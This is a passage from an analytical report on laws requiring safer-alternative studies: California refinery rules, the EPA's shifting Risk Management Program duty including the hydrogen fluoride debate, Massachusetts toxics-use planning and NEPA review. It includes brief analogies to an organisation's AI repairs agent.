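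The state may also revise its rule. The California Department of Industrial Relations opened a rulemaking to amend it and took comments from November 28, 2025 to January 15, 2026.

### Results and costs

In May 2018 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepted that the county and state rules together met its recommendation. Its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* notes one remaining gap in the county's rules. After an accident, a plant may not need to analyse safer systems if investigators recommend only a like-for-like replacement, such as replacing old carbon steel with new carbon steel. The county replied that the state's damage reviews should cover such cases.

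The Board judged the wording of the rules, not their results. Refineries had until October 2020 to analyse the first half of their existing processes and until October 2022 to finish, so the Board's decision can't show whether they chose safer equipment. Accident figures would not easily settle this either, because serious accidents are rare and the state introduced the hierarchy analysis together with damage reviews and stricter checks on safeguards. A sound evaluation would need to compare what refineries recommended and built before and after the rule, preferably alongside similar refineries in other states.

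Refineries can reasonably object that they now must answer similar questions under several sets of rules. The rules reduce some of this duplication. The county accepts hazard analyses that plants have updated to meet state requirements, and the state lets refineries schedule the hierarchy analysis alongside their hazard analysis. But refineries must still do a standalone hierarchy analysis, which takes staff time. After the Richmond fire, there is a good case for requiring this, because the earlier review had become a checklist at the end of another exercise.

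The cost of the Richmond fire seems to support the regulators' case, though that judgement relies on hindsight. The inspector's 2002 proposal involved replacing about 700 feet of pipe and some smaller sections. After the fire, that part of the refinery was out of service for more than eight months, and the state proposed fines of nearly $1 million. But Chevron's own experts described such failures as uncommon, and a refinery has a great deal of pipe. A fair estimate would include the cost of replacing all the pipes that looked equally risky at the time, most of which might never have burst.

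## The US federal rule: adopted, repealed, strengthened and again under repeal

In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked for comments on whether it should require chemical plants to study inherently safer technology, and decided against it. Since then it has adopted such a requirement twice and repealed it once, and in February 2026 it proposed to remove most of the second version. No plant has yet had to comply. The agency repealed the first version before its 2021 compliance deadline and may repeal the second before its deadline of May 10, 2027.

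The duty is part of the federal Risk Management Program, which covers about 11,500 facilities that hold more than a set amount of a listed toxic or flammable substance. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to issue "reasonable regulations" to prevent accidental releases "to the greatest extent practicable". Supporters of the duty stress "greatest extent practicable", while EPA's 2026 proposal relies more on "reasonable".

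### Four versions

The programme has three tiers, and every version of the duty has applied only to processes in the strictest tier.

| Version | Who must study alternatives | What else they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 rule | Refineries, chemical makers and paper mills | Assess whether inherently safer options are practicable |
| 2019 repeal | Nobody | Nothing |
| 2024 rule | Refineries and chemical makers | A higher-risk group must also assess practicability and put at least one measure in place |
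| 2026 proposal | Any industry, but only for new processes | Nothing |

Like New Jersey's rule, the 2017 rule required a plant to document whether a safer option was practicable but did not require the plant to adopt it. EPA repealed this requirement in December 2019, along with most of the other new accident-prevention requirements, for reasons including security, consistency and cost.

The 2024 rule, which is still law, goes further for 662 refineries and chemical plants. A plant is in this higher-risk group if it is within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, uses hydrogen fluoride in a refining process called alkylation, or has had a reportable accident since its last hazard analysis. After each study, the plant must adopt at least one safety measure. This can be an inherently safer design, but a passive safeguard such as a blast wall is also enough, as is a combination of alarms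 and procedures that reduces the risk by as much as a passive safeguard would. A refinery could therefore meet the strictest federal requirement so far and keep using the same chemical in the same quantity.

Under the 2026 proposal, existing processes would be exempt from the duty. Companies designing new ones would have to consider inherently safer options first, then passive, active and procedural measures, and record the results. The agency argues that the design stage is the best time to look for safer technology. In *Rulemaking Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), officials from 19 states, the District of Columbia and a Texas county reply that old plants already in operation pose most of the danger. They add that, without a regular study, owners have a financial incentive to keep repairing old equipment.

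Both points may be right, but companies are most likely to study alternatives voluntarily when they design a new process. EPA quotes industry comments from 1995 saying that such studies were often already part of design. The proposal would therefore keep the duty for new processes, where it is likely to have the least effect on what companies do.

The attorneys general calculate that the proposal would cut coverage by 92%, from 4,429 processes to 350 a year. This overstates the difference, because it compares all existing processes with one year's new ones. Plants must update their hazard analyses every five years, so the 2024 rule would produce roughly 900 studies a year, and the cut would be closer to 60%.

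The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reports that the agency had received about 31,000 comments by August 2026, and predicts a final rule late in the year. The agency had apparently not issued one by early December. The law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) notes that each version of the rule has led to lawsuits, most of them still pending but dormant, and predicts that the next version will too. A company that ignored the duty in 2017 has so far lost nothing by waiting.

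### Costs and the break-even point

EPA's main objection to the 2024 rule is its cost. The agency estimates that implementing the required measures would cost $168.7 million a year, about two-thirds of the rule's total cost. From 2014 to 2023, accidents at the affected plants caused an average of $277.57 million in damage a year, counting only harms that EPA could price. The measures would therefore have to prevent about 60% of that damage to cover their cost. Including the studies that must come first raises the annual cost to $208.9 million and the break-even point to 75%. EPA says it knows of no data suggesting that the measures would prevent even half the damage.

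One extra measure per plant probably would not prevent 60% of the damage, so the agency has a good case on these figures. But the figures cover only some of the harm. The attorneys general point out that in 2024 the agency listed kinds of damage it had not priced, including lost productivity, the cost of emergency response, lower property values, environmental damage and catastrophes.

Catastrophes could matter most, because a ten-year average of accident damage can miss them. If the measures prevented 20% of the recorded damage, they would save about $56 million a year. To cover the full $208.9 million, they would also have to prevent about $153 million a year of other harm. Removing a 1% yearly chance of a $15 billion disaster would be worth roughly that much, but even with that risk present, there would be a 90% chance of no such disaster in the ten years on record. These numbers are illustrative,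 and nobody has shown that the 2024 measures would remove such a risk.

By the same estimates, requiring the higher-risk plants only to study alternatives and assess their practicability would cost them about $40 million a year. A 15% cut in accident damage would cover that cost, not counting whatever the plants chose to spend on improvements. EPA argues that an assessment with no duty to act on it is paperwork that would probably not improve safety. That seems too strong, since about half of New Jersey's plants reported at least one new measure after their first reviews, although it isn't clear how many of those measures the reviews caused.

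### Why accident records can't settle the question

The agency has drawn different conclusions from much the same evidence. In 2019 it found that accident rates in places that already had similar duties were no lower than national rates, and concluded that a national duty would probably not reduce accidents. By 2022, when it proposed restoring the duty, it had decided that the relevant industries in New Jersey had too few accidents, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion. It based this partly on comments from that state's environmental department.

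The 2022 position is the sounder one, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose the true rate in New Jersey is one accident a year. We would expect ten accidents in ten years, but the actual number will vary by chance. If accidents happen independently of one another, the probability of exactly k accidents in the decade is:

e^(−10) × 10^k / k!

The probabilities of zero to five accidents add up to about 7%, so about one decade in 15 would have half the expected number of accidents or fewer even if safety had not changed.

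A real improvement is even easier to miss. Suppose a duty to study alternatives halved the rate, to one accident every two years. At the usual 5% threshold, the drop would be statistically significant only if there were four or fewer accidents in the decade, which would happen about 44% of the time. Over twenty years the chance of detecting the improvement would rise to about 79%, but by then so much else would have changed in the industry that it would be hard to attribute the drop to the duty.

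The 2019 comparison also had a problem that more data wouldn't fix. A state with many hazardous plants close to homes has more reason to adopt such a duty, so its accident rate may have been higher to begin with.

None of this is evidence that the duty works. When the agency restored the duty, it relied on the views of the Chemical Safety Board and other researchers, on case studies and on its own technical judgement. A case study of an accident such as the Richmond fire can show how a safer design might have prevented it, but not how often compulsory studies lead to safer designs.

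A national duty would be easier to test than New Jersey's. The plants in the higher-risk group had 50 accidents in 2014 and 35 in 2023. At about 40 accidents a year, a halving would probably be detectable within a year, and a 10% cut might be detectable after ten years. EPA now cites the lack of specific data as a reason to remove the duty, but if it removes the duty before May 2027, nobody will be able to collect the most useful data. EPA does propose to ask companies which safer designs they considered for new processes, which they adopted and why they rejected the others. The answers would help show whether studies change designs, but not whether the studies prevent accidents.

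Organisations that use AI would have the same difficulty with their worst failures, but less with everyday ones. If the housing association's agent handles thousands of emails a month, the association could soon measure a change in the number of misdirected repairs. A leak of every tenant's file might never happen with either design, so a few years without one would be little evidence that one design is safer than the other.

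### Are accidents falling anyway?

In its 2026 proposal, EPA argues that accidents are already falling without the duty. It counted 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, a 45% drop. The number of facilities also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, but accidents per facility dropped by about 40%. Among refineries and chemical makers in the strictest tier, accidents fell from 65 to 37.

The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former agency staff, objects in its *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that these figures predate the 2024 duties. This is true, but it doesn't answer the agency's point that accidents fell without those duties.

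A better objection is that the 2023 figure is probably too low. *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment, Air Alliance Houston* (2026), filed by the environmental law group Earthjustice and 11 other organisations, explains that plants update their risk plans every five years, so many recent accidents are not yet in the agency's database. The attorneys general note that the agency acknowledged this delay when preparing the 2024 rule.

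Earthjustice counted 1,829 incidents from 2011 to 2020 in the April 2026 version of the database. Those are the latest ten years for which reports should be complete. That is about 182 incidents a year, the same as the average for 2004 to 2025. Incidents with reported harm averaged 126 a year from 2011 to 2020 and 128 a year from 2004 to 2025.

These averages cast doubt on the size of the fall, but they don't rule one out. A ten-year average hides any trend within the decade, and the two sides may not be counting the same incidents. It would be fairer to compare data only up to 2020, or to wait until about 2028, when plants should have reported all their accidents from 2023.

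*Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that releases causing injury or death have increased by nearly 50% in recent years. That could be true even if total accidents have fallen.

The agency also argues that the 2024 rule would burden plants that are already safe. It calculates that 72% of the higher-risk group had no reportable accident from 2019 to 2023, and notes that most accidents with effects beyond the site happened at plants outside the group. But the group had 91 of the 335 such accidents between 2014 and 2023, or 27%, although it makes up less than 6% of all facilities. Part of this excess arises because having an accident is one of the ways a plant enters the group.

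The agency makes a similar argument about plants within a mile of each other. It knows of no accident at one of these plants that set off another at a neighboring plant, but it accepts that people near such clusters have experienced more frequent accidents. Whether the accidents are connected makes little difference to those people.

### Hydrogen fluoride

Some refineries use hydrogen fluoride as a catalyst for alkylation, which turns light gases into a high-octane ingredient of petrol. EPA describes hydrogen fluoride as lethal at 30 parts per million. In June 2019 a fire and explosions hit the hydrogen fluoride unit at a Philadelphia refinery. According to a press report that Earthjustice quotes, the worst case in the refinery's own risk plan was a release of 143,262 pounds in ten minutes, forming a cloud that could travel more than seven miles and affect over a million people.

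Refineries have at least three alternatives to hydrogen fluoride: sulphuric acid, solid acid catalysts and ionic liquids, which are salts that are liquid at fairly low temperatures. EPA accepts that refineries have used such alternatives successfully and that they are potentially safer. Chevron and Honeywell announced the first commercial ionic-liquid unit in 2021. But the agency found estimates of $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing a hydrogen fluoride unit. It also warns of risk shifting, which a study may not reveal in advance.

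The agency argues that hydrogen fluoride doesn't stand out in the accident record. The 139 facilities that used it had a combined average of 4.5 accidents a year, or 0.032 per facility, and several other chemicals, including phosgene and chlorine dioxide, had higher rates. But these rates mostly reflect how well plants have controlled the chemical. They are a poor measure of how many people it could kill if the controls failed, which is the reason for looking for a substitute.

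The refineries that use it for alkylation also have a worse record. The 43 refineries averaged 1.42 accidents and $31.8 million of damage each over the ten years. Six of them accounted for 89% of the damage, and the agency tentatively concludes from this that most refineries manage the risk effectively. That may be true, but serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell whether a refinery avoided them through good management or luck.

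Recorded damage alone could not justify replacing hydrogen fluoride at a typical refinery. The average damage over ten years was less than the lowest estimate of the cost of converting a unit, and conversion would have prevented only part of that damage. The case for replacement therefore rests almost entirely on the risk of a disaster that has not yet happened.

EPA says that owners are "in the best position" to decide whether to switch. Owners do know their plants best, but a refinery would pay for the conversion, while much of the benefit would go to its neighbours. The refinery's knowledge is a good reason to have it do the study, but a weaker one for letting it make the final decision.

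The agency warns that a duty to act might make refineries less willing to consider more expensive options, even ones that would prevent more accidents. California's duty to adopt had the same weakness. The agency could address this by having independent engineers do the study, or by keeping the study and dropping only the duty to act. Instead, it proposes to drop both the study and the duty for existing refineries.

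The 2024 rule is less demanding than the $900 million estimate suggests, because a refinery can reject a new catalyst as impracticable and choose a passive safeguard instead. The agency estimates that the required measures will cost all 662 plants a total of about $1.7 billion over ten years, enough for fewer than two conversions at the highest price. It evidently didn't expect many refineries to replace hydrogen fluoride.

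### Enforcement one plant at a time

EPA prefers targeted enforcement to a general duty, as it did in 2019. It would identify plants with poor prevention programmes, especially those that have had accidents, and use enforcement action to make them adopt safer technology where appropriate. This would put the cost on plants with the worst records and let officials choose measures to suit each plant. The agency also considers a past accident one of the best predictors of future ones.

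The drawback is that enforcement will often come after the first accident, which may be acceptable for a small leak but would be too late for a large cloud of hydrogen fluoride. Officials also usually need to show that a plant has broken a rule, and a refinery can comply with every rule while storing enough hydrogen fluoride to endanger a city. Enforcement is reasonable for badly managed risks, but it does little about large hazards that a company manages well. The Chemical Safety Board called the proposal "a significant step backward", according to Safety+Health's *EPA's proposed chemical safety revisions would 'hinder' good practices, safety board says*.

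The agency has also asked for comments on a compromise that would keep the duty to act for plants at "heightened risk". These could include plants that failed to report accidents, had an accident that injured people off site, or had several serious violations. Owners could apply for an exemption by showing that they were dealing with the risk in another way. The compromise would probably cost much less than the 2024 rule. But all the suggested criteria depend on a plant's past record, so they would miss a well-run refinery that has a large stock of hydrogen fluoride but has had no serious accidents.

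## Massachusetts: planning to use fewer toxic chemicals

In Massachusetts, it is easier to check EPA's claim that a study is just paperwork if nobody has to act on it. For about three decades, the state has required factories to plan how they could use and waste less of their toxic chemicals, without requiring them to carry out the plans. The plans cover everyday use and waste rather than rare accidents, so there are results to examine every year.

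The state legislature passed the Toxics Use Reduction Act unanimously in 1989. Both an industry association and a public-interest group backed the law, according to *Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)* from the Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI), a public body at the University of Massachusetts Lowell that helps firms find safer methods.

### What firms have to do

The Act applies to a facility if it has at least ten full-time employees, is in manufacturing or one of several other industries, and uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical. The usual thresholds are 25,000 pounds a year for chemicals the facility makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for other uses, such as cleaning. Thresholds are lower for the most dangerous substances. In 2024 the Act covered 425 facilities, which together used 130 of the more than 1,700 listed chemicals, according to the *Reporting Year 2024 Toxics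 Use Reduction Information Release* (2026) from MassDEP, the state's environmental regulator.

Every year, each facility reports how much of each chemical it used, how much left the site in its products and how much became "byproduct". *Content of Report*, in the Code of Massachusetts Regulations, defines byproduct as waste before any treatment or release, so a factory can't lower this figure by fitting a filter to a chimney. The housing association could keep a similar account for its repairs agent, recording how many tenants' files the agent opened and how many it needed to book the repairs.

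Every two years, the facility also writes or updates a plan. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 11*, the part of the Act on plans, requires a "comprehensive economic and technical evaluation" of ways to reduce each chemical in each production unit. The firm must consider using a different chemical, changing the process and redesigning the product, among other techniques. For each measure it chooses, it must estimate the costs and savings and set a schedule. It must also notify its employees six months before the plan is due and ask them for suggestions.

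A senior manager and a state-certified planner both sign the plan. MassDEP sets the skills and work experience that planners need. The planner, whom the firm pays, certifies that the plan meets the state's criteria, not that the firm has chosen the best option. Even so, a trained person has to sign the analysis, which might have made it harder for the Richmond refinery to get by with a checklist.

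The full plan stays at the facility, and the state receives only a summary. MassDEP doesn't approve plans, although it audits several a year. A firm that finds a cheaper and safer method doesn't have to adopt it.

Firms pay an annual fee that depends on how many workers they have and how many listed chemicals they use. The fees fund the regulator, TURI and a separate office that gives firms free, confidential advice. TURI runs training courses, awards grants and tests less toxic cleaning products in its laboratory. A small firm without a chemist can therefore get help finding safer alternatives. None of the chemical-accident rules described so far provides help on this scale.

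### Results since 2007

The state changed its reporting rules in 2006, so MassDEP measures progress from 2007. It counts only chemicals and industries that have had to report under the same thresholds ever since. The figures below are in millions of pounds.

| | 2007 | 2024 | Change | Change after adjusting for production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 792 | 375 | −53% | −71% |
| Byproduct | 75 | 51 | −33% | −59% |
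| Shipped in products | 271 | 227 | −16% | −49% |
| Released on site | 6.2 | 1.6 | −74% | −84% |
| Sent elsewhere for treatment, recycling or disposal | 25 | 27 | +6% | −35% |

The last column adjusts for changes in production. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 machine parts one year and produces 100 pounds of byproduct. The next year it makes 900 parts and produces 80 pounds. Its byproduct has fallen by 20%, but partly because it made fewer parts. Dividing 80 by 0.9 gives 89 pounds, so the adjusted reduction is 11%. By MassDEP's index, production rose 63% between 2007 and 2024, which is why the adjusted reductions in the table are larger than the raw ones.

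MassDEP says that many facilities carry out measures from their plans, but it doesn't specify what share in its latest release. That makes it hard to connect the reductions to the plans.

### Other explanations for the fall

Lower production could also explain the drop in chemical use, and the adjustment only partly accounts for it. One company, Styrolution, accounted for more than a quarter of all reported use in 2007 and stopped operating in Massachusetts in 2014. Adjusted use fell by 25% the following year, although the production index fell by only 1%. The adjustment evidently didn't count most of the closure as lost production, probably because the index relies on ratios that firms report, and a closed plant reports none.

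Without Styrolution, the raw fall in use would be at most 37%, and the adjusted fall at most about 61%. Byproduct is a better measure than use because it hardly changed when Styrolution left. Closures can still affect it, though, and another one explains most of the large drop in sulphuric acid waste in 2024. Adjusted byproduct was already down 52% by 2023, before that drop.

Reporting thresholds cause a different problem. If a factory cuts its use of a solvent from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, it no longer has to report the solvent, so a 2% reduction looks like a 100% reduction. EPA's *2004 Progress Report* on a Harvard research project describes a study of this effect in Massachusetts, which found that up to 40% of the state's reported decline in toxic releases might come from chemicals dropping below the thresholds. Of the 26 facilities that stopped reporting in 2024, 13 had fallen below a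 threshold and nine had closed.

The figures also leave out quantities that firms claim as trade secrets, which came to 163 million of the 561 million pounds used in 2024. In a report on pollution and environmental justice, TURI (2026) warns that the facilities' data "may be incomplete or erroneous".

Firms may also have switched to chemicals that aren't on the list, which would be a form of risk shifting. The state first collected figures on DINP, a chemical that softens plastics, in 2024, and it ranked ninth that year, at almost 12 million pounds. A factory that had switched to DINP earlier would have appeared to be reducing its use of toxic chemicals.

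Switching to chemicals that the state has since added to its list can explain little of the fall by weight. In 2024, firms openly reported only about 26 million pounds of chemicals outside the group that MassDEP tracks, while use within the group had fallen by 417 million pounds since 2007. Chemicals that are still unlisted don't appear in the data, and firms may not know that they are using some of them. TURI's *PFAS Tracking Required Under TURA* notes that manufacturers claim a third of the PFAS (a family of very long-lasting chemicals) on the market as confidential business information.

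The trends for individual solvents are more encouraging. In 2008, 27 facilities reported using 536,000 pounds of trichloroethylene, which the state classes as a higher-hazard substance. In 2024, six facilities used 30,000 pounds. Some firms may have switched to n-propyl bromide, another solvent for removing grease. Only two facilities reported using it in 2015, but 23 did in 2016, when the state lowered the reporting threshold. Those 23 used only 103,000 pounds, about a third of the drop in trichloroethylene use by then, and n-propyl bromide use had fallen to 37,000 pounds by 2024.

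### Comparisons between states

To estimate what firms would have done without the Act, we need to compare firms that had to plan with similar firms that didn't, because statewide totals don't include that comparison. *Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007) made it for just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the United States. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and the study tested whether plants in those states changed more than plants elsewhere. It compared the total weight of their toxic releases, their efforts to prevent pollution at source and the number of chemicals they reported.

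Plants required to plan cut their releases more than other plants did and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at source. The extra reduction is usually estimated at about 30%, but the study's abstract doesn't include that figure or an estimate of how long the effect lasted, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

This design helps rule out rival explanations such as a national recession or a change in federal reporting rules, which would affect both groups of plants. Threshold effects are harder to rule out, because a firm that has to pay a fee and write a plan for each chemical above the threshold has an extra reason to get just below it.

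States that passed planning laws may also have already differed from those that didn't. In EPA's workshop collection *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), Michael Kraft and colleagues studied 11,353 facilities between 1991 and 1997. Conservation group membership best explained a state's ratio of firms cutting releases to firms increasing them. States with more members may also be more likely to pass planning laws, so in a simple comparison, the effects of local pressure could look like effects of the law.

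Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied a broader set of state programmes, with features such as technical help, grants, awards and filing fees. They followed 6,486 factories that reported every year from 1988 to 2003, so factories that closed or stopped reporting could not create a false effect. The programmes cut a factory's annual releases by 11% to 15% on average.

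The estimated cut was 28% in states that started their programmes before 1990, but Bui and Kapon found no statistically significant direct effect in states that started after 1990. They suggest that factories in those states had already learned from others in the same industry elsewhere. If so, studies that compare states will underestimate the programmes' benefits, because factories in states without a programme also improve.

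That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the early states is weaker than the 28% suggests. The data start in 1988, and 61% of the factories were in states that had adopted a programme by the end of 1989, so there is very little data from before adoption for those states. In the raw averages, their releases were slightly higher after adoption. The estimated cut appears only when the model adjusts for other differences between factories, states and years.

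### Why planning might work

The explanation that best fits Coglianese and Lazer's theory is that planning makes managers notice savings they had overlooked. A factory that wastes a solvent pays both to buy it and to dispose of it. TURI (2026) says that many kinds of firms have gained economically from safer chemicals under the Act, although TURI is part of the programme it is assessing. Bennear's finding that plants did more to prevent pollution at source is consistent with this explanation, but they could also have done so for other reasons.

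Publicity may be one reason factories in planning states did better. Massachusetts publishes most of the annual figures, and managers may dislike seeing their factory near the top of a list. But only the extra figures on use and byproduct could explain the difference, because the federal government already published toxic releases for factories in every state. Researchers also disagree about whether publishing releases works. Bui and Kapon cite two studies that found strong effects from the federal register and two that found little or none.

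Firms might also cut back because they fear a stricter law. That fear should matter most in states with a numerical target for reducing releases, which Bui and Kapon examined separately. Total releases in those states rose after the programmes began. The rise disappeared when the researchers excluded chemicals that the Clean Air Act already regulated, but factories made no further significant cuts once the target date had passed. Only 11 states had targets, so this is weak evidence either way.

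The evidence for technical help is better. Factories in states that offered it reduced their releases, but only of chemicals that weren't already under conventional regulation. Filing fees and penalties for not reporting also had an effect, but only on chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. These results suggest that a law that copied the duty to plan without the public technical help would leave out something useful.

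None of these studies isolates the effect of the certified planner or the written plan. Massachusetts introduced the planner, the fee, the public figures and the free advice as parts of one programme. Bennear's study can show that planning laws made a difference, but not which part of the laws was responsible.

### Whether the effect fades

A factory's first plan will probably find the easiest savings, so later plans may find less. The Act seems to allow for this. After one plan and two updates, a firm can write a plan to save energy, water or other resources instead, but must return to toxic chemicals in the next planning round. The firm can also set up a general environmental management system and report on its progress.

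The evidence for fading is mixed. Bui and Kapon found that the benefits of learning from other states wore off slowly. In New Jersey, the share of facilities acting fell only a little between the two rounds of reviews. In Massachusetts, byproduct per unit of production fell by about 3% a year from 2007 to 2015 and then faster, by about 7% a year, to 2024. But closures contributed to the later fall, and there is no comparison group for those years. New chemicals and equipment may also have given factories options that their earlier plans couldn't have included.

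### Why accidents are a harder case

Coglianese and Nash (2006) put planning to prevent chemical accidents in the same class of regulation as planning to reduce pollution. In the Harvard project's model, planning duties seem most likely to be cheaper than other kinds of regulation under much the same conditions that Coglianese and Lazer set out. Accident prevention seems to meet those conditions. But a planning duty can be the cheapest option and still achieve less than the one in Massachusetts did.

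The main reason is that a factory that wastes less solvent saves money every week, while a plant that replaces a tank of chlorine may never recover the cost. AI has both kinds of alternative. If the housing association switches to a smaller model, its monthly bill will probably go down. If it stops the agent from opening tenants' files, staff will have to do more of the work, and the association will save money only if the change prevents a leak. A duty to plan is more likely to lead to the first change than the second.

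Results are also harder to see, because serious accidents are too rare to show a trend in one state. The Massachusetts figures can't make up for this, because they measure how much of a chemical a plant uses in a year, not how much is on site when an accident happens. A plant that takes one large delivery a year reports the same use as one that takes a small delivery every week. The figures also add up pounds regardless of how dangerous each chemical is. Bleach is on the list, and in 2024 it was the third most used chemical in the state. A water plant that replaced its chlorine gas with enough bleach to do the same job would report roughly the same weight of listed chemicals as before, even though a leak could no longer send a poisonous cloud over the neighbourhood.

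Hydrogen fluoride, the chemical at the centre of the federal dispute over refineries, has not followed the general trend. Massachusetts has treated it as a higher-hazard substance since 2016. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of facilities reporting it fell from 25 to 21, but the amount they used doubled, from about 201,000 pounds to 408,000.

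## US environmental review: alternatives studied under the eye of the courts

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969, has required US federal agencies to publish their studies of alternatives, whereas a Massachusetts factory keeps its full plan on site. Opponents can challenge the agencies' studies in court. The requirement applies to federal agencies, but it also affects many private projects because they need a federal permit.

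NEPA's main requirement is that an agency write an environmental impact statement before taking a "major" federal action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must set out the likely effects, the harm the agency can't avoid and the alternatives. For decades, central regulations also made agencies publish a draft, invite comments from other agencies, tribes and the public, and respond to serious objections in the final version. According to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA Change Agency Decisionmaking* (2025), the vast majority of federal actions go through a quicker review or none.

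The U.S. Supreme Court case *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) illustrates what an agency compares. In 1978 a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service studied five levels of development, from none to a resort with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers at a time. It recommended the second-highest level, with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers.

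Doing nothing, called the no-action alternative, is the baseline for the other alternatives, but it can still lead to harm. The Forest Service expected people to build on private land in the valley even without a resort, and it expected their cars, fireplaces and wood stoves to push air quality below state standards unless local governments acted.

An agency has some freedom in choosing this baseline. In a 2025 case, an appeals court accepted an assumption by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) that a power company would build a new gas turbine whether or not the commission approved the pipeline meant to supply it. This assumption tends to make refusing the pipeline look less worthwhile, because the turbine is built under both options.

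### How the purpose decides the options

Each study has a statement of "purpose and need", and the agency doesn't have to study options that wouldn't serve that purpose. The Forest Service's stated purpose was to evaluate the potential for skiing at the Sandy Butte site, so all its alternatives were different amounts of development on one mountain. This scope was less narrow than it looks, because a 1970 study had identified the mountain as the state's best site for a major ski resort.

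Courts usually accept the agency's purpose. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, describes a case in which FERC refused to consider a wider range of alternatives to a gas pipeline. The court agreed that the additional alternatives would not serve the purpose of carrying natural gas to the customer. In another case, the court allowed the Forest Service to study only its own proposal and no action in depth, and to discuss briefly 11 options it had rejected. FERC also avoided a detailed study of removing some dams because it reasonably concluded that removal was infeasible. A feasibility clause in the chemical rules works the same way.

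Courts still find fault with some agency reviews. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of recent rulings, describes an Alaska case in which the Forest Service built assumptions about future growth into a project's purpose. The court found that this effectively decided the outcome in advance and ruled out reasonable alternatives.

The housing association could do the same thing without meaning to. If it says its purpose is "to process repair emails with an AI agent", it rules out the web form and the fixed rules before anyone has compared them. If the purpose is to get urgent repairs done quickly and correctly, all of these options stay in the comparison. But a purpose can also be too broad. "Keeping homes in good condition" would bring in new boilers and better windows, and the association could never finish the comparison. A rule for AI should probably require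 a purpose that describes the result for the people affected and doesn't mention the technology.

### Procedure, not outcome

Opponents of the ski resort argued that the Forest Service had not dealt properly with the harm to air quality and to the valley's mule deer. An appeals court agreed, and ruled that the Service had to develop measures to limit the harm before it issued a permit. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Once the Service had studied the effects properly, it could have approved the resort under NEPA even if the entire deer herd would be lost.

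NEPA therefore requires only analysis. The Court contrasted it with a transport law that lets the government use parkland for a project only if there is no "prudent and feasible alternative".

The Court still thought NEPA's procedures were almost certain to affect what agencies decided. An agency would learn about the harm before committing its money, and publication would give critics and local governments a chance to respond.

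### What judges can do

The Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* notes that lawsuits to enforce the Act began almost immediately. Judges ask whether the agency took a "hard look" at the project's consequences. If it didn't, they can cancel its approval, or leave the approval in place and send the study back for correction. They can't make the agency choose a less harmful option. But a cancelled approval can delay a project by years, so both the developer and the agency have a strong reason to get the study right.

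In one 2025 case, an appeals court found that federal regulators had not looked hard enough at how a rule on liquefied natural gas would affect public safety. In another, the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees much federal land, compared options using one standard and then approved a version that departed from it. The court faulted the Bureau for not adequately explaining why. Answers like those in the Richmond refinery's checklist would have been risky under this system, because opponents with lawyers would have read them. The drawback is that some opponents want to stop the project and have no use for a better study.

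Danko and colleagues count 471 appeals-court decisions on NEPA between 2006 and 2025. The average was 23 a year until 2024, and there were 32 in 2025. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* counts 387 appeals-court cases between 2013 and 2022, while Danko and colleagues count 234 decisions for the same years, so the two probably define a case differently. Both numbers are small for a law that applies across the federal government, but neither includes disputes that ended in the lower courts.

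Agencies usually win in court. Of the 31 appeals in 2025 that Danko and colleagues scored, agencies won 22, lost three and had mixed results in six. The threat of a lawsuit can still matter, because agencies can fix or abandon their weakest studies before a court reviews them, and even a project that survives a challenge may have to wait. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permitting, concludes that the lawsuits mostly serve to delay projects.

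### Whether reviews change decisions

Several studies have compared what agencies first proposed with what they finally approved. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 impact statements from a 22-year period. Agencies changed the alternatives in 78 of them, and in 69 they credited public comments. They changed their plans for limiting harm in 45, and credited comments every time. They switched to a different preferred alternative less often. The abstract reports these switches as both 21 of 104 statements and 11%, which don't match.

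These are the agencies' own explanations, and an agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to say it listened. Also, a changed alternative isn't always less harmful.

*NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate* (Ruple and Capone, 2016) measured harm more directly. It found that final decisions on oil and gas projects in four western states had substantially less environmental impact than the original proposals. Most of the reduction came between the draft and final statements, when the public comments. Statements that considered a broader range of alternatives also produced larger reductions. Other environmental laws and market changes may explain part of this, but Ruple and Capone conclude that they can't explain all of it.

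A company that expects to compromise may ask for more wells than it wants, so some of the reduction may only reflect bargaining. It is also uncertain whether studying more alternatives leads to larger reductions, because agencies may study more options for controversial projects, which would face more pressure to shrink anyway.

In *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, the same researchers then looked at 16 reviews of federal land-use plans from 2004 to 2014 (Ruple and Capone, 2017). They found that the revised plans put significantly more protective conditions on land use, with no statistically significant change in jobs or the pace of drilling. With only 16 plans, though, they could easily have missed a moderate economic cost.

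None of these studies compares projects that went through a review with similar projects that didn't, as Bennear's study did for factory planning laws. They suggest that reviews probably change many projects, but we can't tell from them how much harm the reviews prevent.

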